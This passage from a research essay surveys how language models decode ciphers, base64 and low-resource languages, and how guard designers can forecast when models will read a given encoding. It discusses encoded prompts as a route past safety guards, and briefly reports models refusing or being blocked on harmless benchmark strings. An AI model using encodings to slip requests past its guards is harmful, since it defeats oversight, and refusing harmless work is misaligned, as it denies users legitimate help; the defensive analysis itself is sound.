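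Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, enciphered 501 texts in nine ways and had models decipher all 4,509 results without telling them the method. They measured both how often models recovered a text exactly and how similar the answers were to the originals, based on how many characters would have to change. When each letter was shifted three places, GPT-4o mini recovered 41% of the texts exactly, and its average similarity was 0.86 out of 1.

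That 0.86 is best compared with the models' similarity scores of about 0.2 on text encrypted with AES, a modern standard cipher. The AES keys were random, so nobody could have deciphered the text, and 0.2 is roughly the similarity between any two stretches of English. GPT-4o's result on Atbash is borderline. 12% of its answers were exact, but its average similarity was 0.51, well above chance.

Similarity can also overstate understanding. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models underlying two guards could decode, they noticed that many prompts share a standard opening. A response that reproduces the opening can reach a similarity of 0.9 without containing the harmful part. They therefore accepted an inexact answer only if its similarity was at least 0.75 and it contained at least 60% of the words that carry the content. For text in reversed word order, they ignored the order and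 required 80% of those words. A rule like this measures fluency better than exact match or similarity alone.

A cipher test needs a correct answer key under any scoring rule, so anyone building a test should generate the answers with a program. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes cipher problems at three levels of difficulty, and the printed examples for the two harder levels are both wrong, though the actual test items may be sound. `NWTPYE` with a shift of eleven decodes to CLIENT, not CIPHER. A cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed partner cannot turn HELLO into `KFPQA`, because both Ls would have to become the same letter.

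### Length, style and wording

Longer texts give a model more chances to make mistakes. In CipherBank, o1 deciphered 48% of texts that averaged 70 characters and 34% of those that averaged 182. o1-mini fell from 34% to 17%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, at 49% and 48%. If Claude had been making independent mistakes, its score would have fallen sharply. It seems either to have solved a given cipher at both lengths or at neither, or to have used the extra context in longer texts to correct its mistakes.

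There is good evidence that models repair decoding errors by guessing from context. Li and colleagues inserted noise into the 40 most predictable texts, which makes it harder to guess a word from its neighbours. Claude's score fell from 59% to 25% and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. Scores also dropped when digits were part of the cipher, since context gives little help in guessing something like a passport number. Maskey and colleagues found a similar but milder effect in Shakespearean English, where exact matches fell by 9 to 16 points for the three strongest models. Results on ordinary prose matter most for designing a guard, because most requests are ordinary prose.

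Some encodings are hard because they make the text much longer. The Bacon cipher replaces each letter with five symbols and is easy to undo with a fixed table, but it multiplied the number of tokens by almost eight, and none of the models that Maskey and colleagues tested decoded more than 1% of the texts correctly. Morse code also makes text much longer, yet Claude 3.5 recovered 96% of the Morse texts exactly, presumably because Morse code is common on the web. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models read only the encodings that occur in their training data. That describes the chat models of 2024 well, but GPT-4o could already write a correct decoder for shift ciphers that it couldn't decode itself.

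The test set-up can affect scores as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o scored 38% on letter shifts in CipherBank, 66% in the study by Maskey and colleagues and 100% in Musawi and Lu's best case. CipherBank used a shift of thirteen on texts full of names and numbers, and the model had to infer the rule. Maskey and colleagues used a shift of three on more varied texts, without naming the cipher. Adding one example of each cipher to the prompt raised their score from 66% to 90%. Musawi and Lu's best case also used a shift of three, but the prompt stated the shift and the texts were plain English words. When they told the model to output only the answer, its average score at a shift of six fell from 40% to 11%.

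Forecasters can't build a trend from an old model's score on one test and a new model's score on another. Any curve they fit should use a single test with fixed prompts.

### Base64 without tools

*Base64Bench*, published in October 2025, tested base64 on 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common phrases to long random sequences. Each model encoded and decoded every string without tools and with reasoning turned off, or set to the minimum for GPT-5, which can't turn it off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7% and GPT-5 got 65.8%. When answers with a similarity of at least 0.95 to the correct one also counted, the two Claude models scored 91.6% and 89.7%.

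These averages combine reading with writing, and most models were better at reading. They also weight random strings heavily, and those are harder than prose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded random strings of about 130 characters perfectly 58% of the time, which means it got about 99.6% of characters right if errors are independent. Memorising words wouldn't be enough to do that, so the model must have learned something close to the rule. Smaller models could decode common words and technical phrases but not random text, as one would expect if they relied on memory alone.

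For a defender, then, base64 was a readable encoding by 2025 even for models that answered at once.

The results omit the strongest Claude models of the time. Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the task or triggered their safety classifiers too often to complete it, although the strings were harmless. The published scores are therefore a lower limit on what the best models of late 2025 could do.

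### The record in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a full rerun of CipherBank, Base64Bench or the letter-shift test on this year's models. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) reports something closer to a spot check. In April 2026, Sweigart sent several chatbots one sentence in ROT13, without naming the cipher, that invited them to call the writer Christopher. OpenAI's Instant 5.2, DeepSeek's fast model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all used the name. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek's model first guessed ROT13 and then confirmed it letter by letter.

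Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did not answer because its safety filter paused the chat. Anthropic's help page warns that base64, hexadecimal and similar strings can trigger the filter. One prompt per model is too few to establish a success rate, but the results suggest that ordinary chatbots now have little trouble with a cipher on which GPT-4o scored 38%.

A later benchmark, *CryptanalysisBench*, is a far more demanding test of a related skill. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) dismiss Vigenère and similar ciphers as toys, "broken since the 19th century", and test models on 191 real cryptographic schemes, most of them entries in competitions held by NIST, the US standards agency. The model works as an agent in a Linux environment. It gets the scheme's source code but not the secret key, and has to write a program that breaks the scheme, for example by recovering the key or forging a message. A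 separate computer holds the secrets and checks the result.

Experts already knew a practical attack on 49 of the schemes. The weakest of the five models, the openly available GLM-5.2, broke 65% of these, and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 86%. When models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but ran out of time to produce a working program.

Since those attacks were public, the models might have been recalling them. To check this, Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a signature scheme, because the efficient attack on it was published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Four of the six models that tried it still recovered the secret in at least one version of the task, and none used the main method from the paper that described the attack.

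The other 142 schemes had almost no known practical attacks. The models broke 14 of them at full strength, but only two because of a flaw in the design. Most of the other 12 breaks exploited mistakes in the supplied code. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, adds that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found new weaknesses in Hawk, another signature scheme, and in a reduced version of AES. Full AES remains unbroken, so the target model can't read AES-encrypted text without the key, and such text doesn't count toward coverage.

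The CryptanalysisBench results strongly suggest that writing a decoder for a stated rule is no longer an obstacle for any of the models tested, including one that anybody can download. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a chatbot will decode an encoded prompt mid-conversation. Here, too, some of the newest models are missing, because safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests.

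### Known and unknown ciphers

To read a known cipher, a model only has to apply a rule. Breaking an unknown cipher is much harder and takes much longer, because the model must find the rule, the key or both, and then judge whether the result is the original message or a coincidence. But a person who sends a model an encoded request wants it to be understood, so they have no reason to hide the rule from the model. A guard's designer should therefore worry mainly about known ciphers and stated rules.

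Results on unknown ciphers were still poor in March 2026. *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn new languages from material in the prompt, used a scrambled alphabet to disguise sentences in several languages. It then asked a model to identify the language, undo the cipher and translate the text. The model usually guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. It often translated the word meanings supplied in the prompt back into the language it had guessed, instead of deciphering the text.

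By the autumn, models with more time and software of their own were solving ciphers that people had failed to solve for centuries. A German radio message of 27 November 1918 used a known method, ADFGVX, with an unknown key. ADFGVX replaces each letter with two symbols from a table and then scrambles the symbols in columns, and both steps depend on a keyword. The blogger prinz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, describes how OpenAI's model found that the keyword "Truppenverschiebung" worked. A book on German ciphers lists that keyword as coming into use on 9 December, which may be why nobody had tried it on an earlier message. The decrypted message reported an English cruiser at Sevastopol, and the model confirmed the arrival in the ship's log.

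The method behind Sir Thomas Urquhart's *Cyphral Distich* of 1653, two lines of 32 numbers at the end of a book, was unknown. In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) asked Anthropic's model to solve any unsolved cipher, and it solved this one in 44 minutes. The model noticed that the book contains 32 numbered appeals just before the cipher. The first number gives the position of a word in the first appeal, the second number gives the position of a word in the second appeal, and so on. The first letters of these words spell out a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. No other frontier model that Jaff had tried over the previous months had produced a verified solution to an important unsolved cipher.

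An AFP article in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), reported that the engineer Carter Church had used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

A chatbot normally replies in far less than 44 minutes, let alone six hours, but an agent that works on a task overnight has that much time. A model that can't read an encoding when it has to answer at once may therefore read it easily when working as an agent. Fluency scores should be reported with whether the model could reason, whether it could run code and how long it had.

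Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little material to work with. Some messages are too short to decipher with certainty, however skilled the reader. A cipher that scrambles the alphabet has 4 × 10^26 possible keys, so identifying the right one takes 88 bits of information. Because English is predictable, each letter supplies about 3.2 of those bits, and a message needs roughly 28 letters before only one key is likely to produce sensible text. A shorter message may have several plausible readings, and neither the target model nor the guard can tell which is right unless the sender has given the key.

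## How well models read low-resource languages

A model has to learn the words of a low-resource language to read it, whereas it can read a cipher by applying a short rule. The leading models of 2023 had learned few words of Yoruba, but the strongest models now score almost as well in Yoruba as in English. The published scores come from three different tests, so the speed of the change is less certain than its direction.

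### African languages in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reports three tests in African languages. The largest gains were on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that the company's research partners translated. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Northern Sotho | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
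| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9 | 76.9 | 58.5 | 37.4 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 | 71.4 |

Most of the questions have four options, so a model that understands nothing should still get about 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did little better than that in every African language except Swahili. The 6.1 for Amharic is far below chance, which suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to give a usable answer at all. The rise from 6.1 to 71.4 therefore exaggerates how much better GPT-4o read the language. (The card's text attributes those two figures to Hausa, but the same passage puts GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap between English and Hausa at 54 points, which fits only the 26.1 in the table.)

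The Yoruba score doubled between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024), while the English score rose by five points. Size also made a big difference. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version, scored within a point of GPT-4o in English but 22 points lower in Yoruba. This suggests that guards, which are usually smaller than the models they protect, will read low-resource languages worse than those models do.

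Another of the tests, Uhura-Eval, measures reading comprehension directly, with questions that fluent speakers helped write in Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 by about 18 points in Hausa and Yoruba but by less than 3 in Amharic, even though it had beaten GPT-4 by 44 points on ARC-Easy in Amharic. The Amharic version of Uhura-Eval has only 77 questions, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two tests. Perhaps GPT-4o recognised enough Amharic words to answer science questions but not enough to follow a passage.

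### Anthropic's scores relative to English

Anthropic reports its Claude models' performance in other languages as a percentage of each model's own English score. An earlier version of *Multilingual support*, a page in its developer documentation, lists five models with Yoruba scores from 52.7% to 80.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the five, scored lowest, and Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, scored highest. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and Opus was then its line of large ones. In Spanish the same two models scored 96.4% and 98.1%, so the small model's weakness barely shows in a language with plenty of text.

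Comparing models within one line gives a better idea of the trend. For Sonnet, the middle line, an even older table from Anthropic extends the record back to October 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 64.9% in Yoruba, Sonnet 3.7 scored 76.7%, Sonnet 4 scored 76.4% and Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 79.7%. The score rose about 12 points between the first two models and only 3 over the next seven months. Some of those 12 points may come from extra reasoning, because Anthropic let Sonnet 3.7 and its successors reason at length before answering, but not Sonnet 3.5.

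OpenAI also saw little change. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the new models as "generally on par with existing models" on a similar test in 13 languages. *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, an article in the language-industry trade publication Slator, compared the published scores with those of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. GPT-5's reasoning version scored slightly higher in Swahili and Yoruba and slightly lower in Arabic and four European languages. Its faster version scored slightly lower in all 13, but OpenAI presents that version as the successor to GPT-4o, so o3 is a demanding comparison. Evidently, a major release can leave fluency in these languages almost unchanged.

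### The switch to Global-MMLU

All of Anthropic's scores up to this point, and OpenAI's for GPT-5, come from translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Anthropic used a version that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Its current table uses Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages, including English, and combines human translations with machine translations that people have corrected.

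In the current version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 98.5% of its English result in Yoruba, Opus 5.5 scores 96.3%, Sonnet 5.5 scores 93.6% and Haiku 5.5 scores 87.0%. Haiku 5.5 is 34 points above Haiku 4.5, but Haiku 4.5 was scored on an older test, which could explain part of the gain. No model appears in both the old and new tables, so the effect of changing the test can't be measured directly.

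Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives Global-MMLU results for several earlier models, which allow an indirect check on the effect of switching tests. Sonnet 4.6 got 76.9% of the questions right in Yoruba and 91.8% in English, a relative score of 83.8%. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 79.7% on the old test, so changing both the model and the test made a difference of only 4 points. Unless the two changes had large, opposite effects, the switch probably explains little of Haiku's 34 points. On Global-MMLU alone, relative scores rose during 2026 from 83.8% for Sonnet 4.6 to 93.6% for Sonnet 5.5.

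Small differences between scores are less reliable. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score. If 1.7% of the Yoruba questions were left out and Fable 5.2 would have got them all wrong, its score would fall from 98.5% to about 96.8%. Scores also vary between runs. Anthropic reported an average of 93.2% over all the languages for Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives 93.6% for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

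The May card also covers two competitors. On the Yoruba questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 84.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.8%. The weakest language was Kyrgyz for Gemini, Igbo for Opus and Yoruba for GPT-5.4. An operator who changes supplier may therefore need to retest the guard in different languages, even if the two models have similar averages.

### What multiple choice reveals about reading

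Multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model reads a language, because the model can guess, rule out implausible options, or recognise a name, a number or a borrowed English word. They can also understate it, because a model may fully understand a question about contract law but lack the legal knowledge to answer it, and most chatbot requests use plainer words than a law exam.

The English score helps to separate reading from knowledge, because the questions are the same. Suppose a model fully understands a share *f* of the Yoruba questions and answers those as accurately as it does in English. It guesses the rest among four options. If *e* is its English score and *y* its Yoruba score, both in percent, then

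*y* = *f* × *e* + (1 − *f*) × 25, and so *f* = (*y* − 25) / (*e* − 25).

For Opus 4.8, this gives (84.4 − 25) / (92.9 − 25), or 87%. The table applies the same formula to the longest series that can be built from published Yoruba scores. Anthropic's documentation doesn't give English accuracies, so the calculation uses an assumed 90% for models that appear only there. Using 85% or 92% instead would change the results by less than two points.

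| Test | Model | Yoruba score as % of English score | Estimated share of questions understood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.0 | 4 |
| ARC-Easy | GPT-4 | 35.3 | 10 |
| ARC-Easy | GPT-4o | 69.4 | 58 |
| MMLU, 14 languages | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64.9 | 51 |
| MMLU, 14 languages | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 76.7 | 68 |
| MMLU, 14 languages | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7 | 72 |
| MMLU, 14 languages | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7 | 35 |
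| Global-MMLU | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8 | 78 |
| Global-MMLU | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.0 | 82 |
| Global-MMLU | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.6 | 91 |
| Global-MMLU | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 98 |

The correction for guessing matters most for the lowest scores. Haiku 4.5 scored 52.7% of its English result, but the formula puts its understanding at about a third, because a model that understood nothing would still score about 28% of its English result by guessing. These estimates are rough because a model that understands a question only well enough to rule out two options looks better than it should, while mistakes in the translations make models look worse than they should.

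A relative score also hides growth in a language when English improves more. GPT-4o answered more of the Swahili science questions correctly than GPT-4 (86.5% against 83.5%), but its score relative to English fell from 93.1% to 91.2% because its English had improved more. A guard's designer needs to know how much the model understands, regardless of how well it does in English. This distortion is smaller in the recent figures, because the English scores in the May card all lie between 91.8% and 94.3%.

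Scores that high leave little room to measure further improvement. MMLU-ProX, which translates a harder version of MMLU into 29 languages, leaves more room. It offers up to ten options per question, which lowers the score from guessing to about 10%. But its questions demand more reasoning, so a low score is even weaker evidence that the model couldn't read the question. *IrokoBench* (2024) isolates reading better. It tests models on human-translated questions in 17 African languages, and then on the same questions translated into English. If a model does much better on the English versions, it can probably answer the questions but has trouble with the language.

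Translation into English is the test that best matches the definition of fluency, because the model has to recover the whole meaning without answer options. Claude 3 Opus was already good at translating into English in early 2024. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) found that it beat strong translation systems, including Google Translate, on 25% of the language pairs tested in that direction, and some of the source languages had very little text. A forecaster who had seen only GPT-4's near-random scores on science questions in African languages would not have expected that. But developers publish multiple-choice scores with each new model far more regularly than translation scores.

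### Languages nobody tracks

Yoruba has the lowest score in every version of Anthropic's table, but it has tens of millions of speakers, so it is not rare. Global-MMLU covers 42 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Anthropic's table and Global-MMLU both omit some languages that OpenAI tested in 2024, such as Northern Sotho, a South African language with several million speakers. GPT-4o raised the ARC-Easy score in that language from 30% to 70%.

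Tests are scarce for much the same reasons as training text. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) attributes the gap between languages to a lack of data and resources, global inequities and socio-economic factors. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, and someone has to translate them or correct a machine translation. For the rarest languages, there may be no professional translators to hire and no translation system good enough to produce a draft. A translated test can also suit the language poorly. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tests models in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast, notes that MMLU includes questions about American laws and customs, which Giriama speakers have little reason to discuss in Giriama. Even when a suitable test exists, a single round of testing can't show a trend.

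The tested languages are also not a fair sample. They tend to have more speakers and more text than the untested ones, and developers have a reason to improve the scores they publish. A model that reads Yoruba at 98% of its English level may read an untested language such as Giriama much less well, but it may still understand some of it. An operator with users in such a language could pay a speaker to write a hundred ordinary sentences and check the model's translations. Repeating this small test with each new model would give the operator a record of how reading ability changes over time.

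### Learning a rule and learning a vocabulary

Reading an unfamiliar language takes far more information than reading a cipher, which explains much of the difference between them. To read a letter shift, a model has to pick one of 25 possibilities, which takes less than 5 bits. A fully scrambled alphabet takes 88 bits. If a language has 10,000 common words and a model has to match each of them to one of 10,000 known meanings, there are 10,000 × 9,999 × … × 1 possible pairings. Identifying the right one takes about 118,000 bits, more than a thousand times as many as the scrambled alphabet. Borrowed words, related languages and compound words greatly reduce the real figure, while grammar adds to it. Even so, a short explanation in a prompt can't substitute for knowing the vocabulary.

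Once models learned to write and run decoders, they could read every cipher with a stated rule and key, but no comparable step lets them read all languages at once. Knowing Swahili helps a model somewhat with related languages, but for each one it still needs text in that language, a dictionary it can consult or a translation tool that someone else has trained.

Even so, models have improved fairly quickly in the languages with published scores. By the estimates above, Claude Sonnet went from understanding about half of the Yoruba questions in late 2024 to about nine-tenths in 2026. Over a similar period, ordinary chatbots went from failing most ROT13 texts to reading one without help in a spot check. Neither case supports assuming that a language or cipher today's model can't read will stay unreadable to models for several years.

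The limited number of languages helps defenders, because a guard's language list could in principle include every language its target model reads. In practice, Llama Guard's and PolyGuard's lists both omit Swahili and Yoruba, which Fable 5.2 reads almost as well as English.

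## Estimating when a model will read a given encoding

A defender can use past models' scores in an encoding to estimate when a future model will be able to read it. The defender fits a curve to the scores, decides what score counts as readable, and finds where the curve reaches that score. The calculation is the same for languages and ciphers.

### The fluency curve

Scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They stay near zero while the encoding is too hard, rise steeply for a while, then level off towards 100%. The logistic function describes such a curve:

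*F* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*c* − *b*)))

Here *F* is fluency as a share between 0 and 1, *c* is the model's general capability, and *b* is the encoding's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty reads half the texts. The steepness *a* determines how fast fluency rises around that point.

The log-odds of *F*, ln(*F* / (1 − *F*)), equal *a*(*c* − *b*), so plotting them against capability turns the curve into a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%, so fluency reaches 80% at a capability of *b* + 1.39/*a*.

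In an invented example, the best available model read 10% of the texts in some encoding a year ago and reads 40% now. If capability grows steadily, years can stand in for *c*. The log-odds rose from −2.20 to −0.41, a gain of 1.79 in a year. Reaching 80% requires another gain of 1.79, so models should get there in about a year. At half that rate it would take two years, and at double the rate it would take six months.

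The threshold also changes the date a good deal. On the same line, models reach 50% in less than three months and 90% in about 17. A defender who sets the threshold at half the texts has nine months less to prepare than one who sets it at 80%.

### Capability instead of release date

Release dates are a poor proxy for capability. Three of the models that Li and colleagues tested on CipherBank came out within eight weeks in late 2024. In order of release, they averaged 45%, 6% and 41%, so no sensible trend over time fits all three.

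An operator also needs a forecast for the model it plans to install, which may be a small, cheap one. Small and large models released in the same month can differ greatly in what they can read, as the Yoruba scores showed. Plotting fluency against capability lets the operator look up the new model's capability score and read its expected fluency off the curve. The forecaster needs dates only for models that don't exist yet, and must then also estimate how fast capability is growing.

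Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that growth at 0.55 units a year for the most capable models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). On their scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If the best current model is half a unit short of the capability an encoding requires, a model would reach it in about 11 months, or in 9 to 13 months using the ends of the confidence interval.

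### Where a capability scale comes from

Such scales build on item response theory, a method test designers developed to compare people who sat different exams. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and models the chance of a right answer with the logistic curve above. A computer then adjusts the abilities and difficulties together until the predicted chances match the actual answers as closely as possible. This puts two groups who sat different exams on one scale, as long as some people sat both exams or some questions appeared in both.

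A defender could use this to link an old cipher test to a new one if several models have scores on both. Without that overlap, the defender can't tell whether a higher score on the new test reflects a better model or an easier test.

Ho and colleagues applied the same curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, because developers often publish only averages. They fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its steepness to one. The research group Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date on a different numerical scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The index now also includes the probability that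 one model is more capable than another. Astra, for instance, has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so the ranking of models that close together is still quite uncertain.

With a published index, a defender has to estimate only *a* and *b* for each encoding. But a single capability score can't describe every model well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed the reverse.

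Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, allowed for more than one kind of capability. A conventional scaling law predicts performance from the computing power used in training. This works within one family of models but not across families, because some developers get more out of the same computing power. Ruan and colleagues predicted performance from benchmark scores instead. They took 77 open models from 21 families and found the weighted averages of their scores that best captured the differences between them. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding one that emphasised reasoning and one that emphasised programming brought the total to about 97%. Cipher forecasts for models that can run code may benefit from giving programming its own weight.

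The study is also the best evidence that S-curves have predictive power. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. Two of the tasks, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, resemble those that matter to a guard's designer. Other researchers had said both abilities appear abruptly in large models. With this many models the rise was smooth, and curves fitted to models that scored barely above chance often predicted correctly where it would occur. The team also published its predictions in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models that September. The predictions held up well.

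### A trial on Atbash

Five models have both a capability score from Ho and colleagues and a CipherBank score for Atbash, the cipher that reverses the alphabet. That is enough for a small trial of the method. The last column comes from a straight line fitted to the log-odds of the five Atbash scores.

| Model | Capability | Atbash texts read (%) | Fitted curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.66 | 2 | 3 |
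| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.97 | 75 | 31 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 68 | 72 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 79 | 88 |

The curve comes within nine points for the four OpenAI models but is 44 points too low for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A curve fitted to the same models' ROT13 scores is also too low for Claude, by about 42 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was evidently much better at ciphers than its average benchmark performance would suggest, so an operator who uses Claude models should fit a separate curve for them or shift the general one. The capability scores for o1 and o1-mini come from their high reasoning settings, which may differ from the settings used in CipherBank.

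The trial forecast is much less accurate with less data. A forecaster in August 2024 who had only the two weakest models would have drawn a line through their scores of 2% and 3%. That line reaches 80% at a capability of 3.05, well beyond GPT-5, and models improving by 0.55 units a year would have taken more than two years to reach that level. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75% eleven weeks after that version of GPT-4o came out, and o1 scored 79% eight weeks later.

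The cause is the flat bottom of the S-curve. CipherBank has 262 texts per cipher, so the two scores represent about five and eight correct answers, and three lucky answers determined the slope. Ho and colleagues think the same bias probably makes their estimates for the newest benchmarks too high, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them. Ruan and colleagues could work with weak models because they had dozens of them rather than two.

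### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a related method for a well-known chart of AI progress. It gives models software tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. For each model, it fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to *47* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein.

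Both methods fit an S-curve and find where it crosses a threshold. METR fits one curve per model across tasks of varying difficulty, whereas a fluency forecast fits one curve per encoding across models. METR also measures difficulty by human working time, which would be a bad measure for encodings, so a fluency forecast has to take difficulty from models' own scores. Large models could decode a paragraph of base64 immediately by 2025, though it takes a person many minutes by hand, and GPT-4 mostly couldn't read Yoruba, which Yoruba speakers read without effort.

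Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty even for software tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fluency curve that wrongly assumes the log-odds follow a straight line would also give wrong dates. A forecaster can check for this by plotting the log-odds and looking for bends.

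The pace of improvement is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the difference between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months, so a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon could be off by about five months even if that doubling time is exactly right. Forecasts of when a model will read a given encoding have the same weakness, because they depend on the model's current fluency as well as how fast it is improving.

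### Scores that distort the curve

If the 10% and 40% in the invented example each came from a test of 100 texts, chance alone would give the crossing date a 95% range of about seven months to two years. With 1,000 texts per test, the range narrows to between 10 and 15 months. A defender testing a cipher has no good reason to stop at 100 texts when a program can easily encode more, but in a rare language the available speakers may not be able to check more than 100.

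Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no log-odds and show only that the encoding is far too hard or far too easy. Exact-match scoring produces many zeros, while counting the content words a model recovers gives usable numbers earlier. The forecaster should correct multiple-choice scores for guessing before fitting the curve. Errors in the answer key lower the curve's ceiling below 100%.

Newer models sometimes score lower than older ones, as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o did on CipherBank. If the newer model is also less capable overall, plotting scores against capability accounts for the drop. Otherwise, the drop should stay in the data because it shows how far individual models deviate from the curve. A lower score doesn't make the encoding safe again, because the older model or a competitor's can still read it. A forecast of when any model will read an encoding should therefore use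 the best score to date.

Refusals are harder to handle because they remove the scores of the strongest models, which are the most informative, as in Base64Bench and CryptanalysisBench. Recording a refusal as a wrong answer would flatten the curve and make the estimated crossing date later, which is dangerous for a defender who relies on it. It is better to leave the score blank and assume that the model reads at least as well as weaker models in the same family. A developer can also test its own model with the safeguards switched off.

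### Reasoning, tools and broken trends

Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past improvement will continue at the same pace. Ho and colleagues found that this assumption failed in 2024. Frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April and by 0.69 afterwards, so a gain of half a unit took less than nine months instead of 17. A forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated progress, which they attribute to reasoning models that were just arriving at the time.

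The break came at different times for different developers, and some skills did not speed up at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that the pace of Anthropic's models did not double in a similar way until late 2025. An operator should therefore base its forecast on its own supplier's models where there are enough of them. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

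Giving a model new tools can immediately make an old curve useless. For example, a value of *a* fitted to scores without a code interpreter can't account for the jump in scores that one brings. Forecasters can address this by keeping separate curves for models that answer immediately, models that reason and models that run code, and using the one that matches the product. When a product gains a code interpreter, its operator should treat every cipher with a stated rule as readable from that day.

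Breaks are also hard to recognise as they happen. Ho and colleagues tested a detector on simulated histories and found that it usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the histories that contained none.

### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

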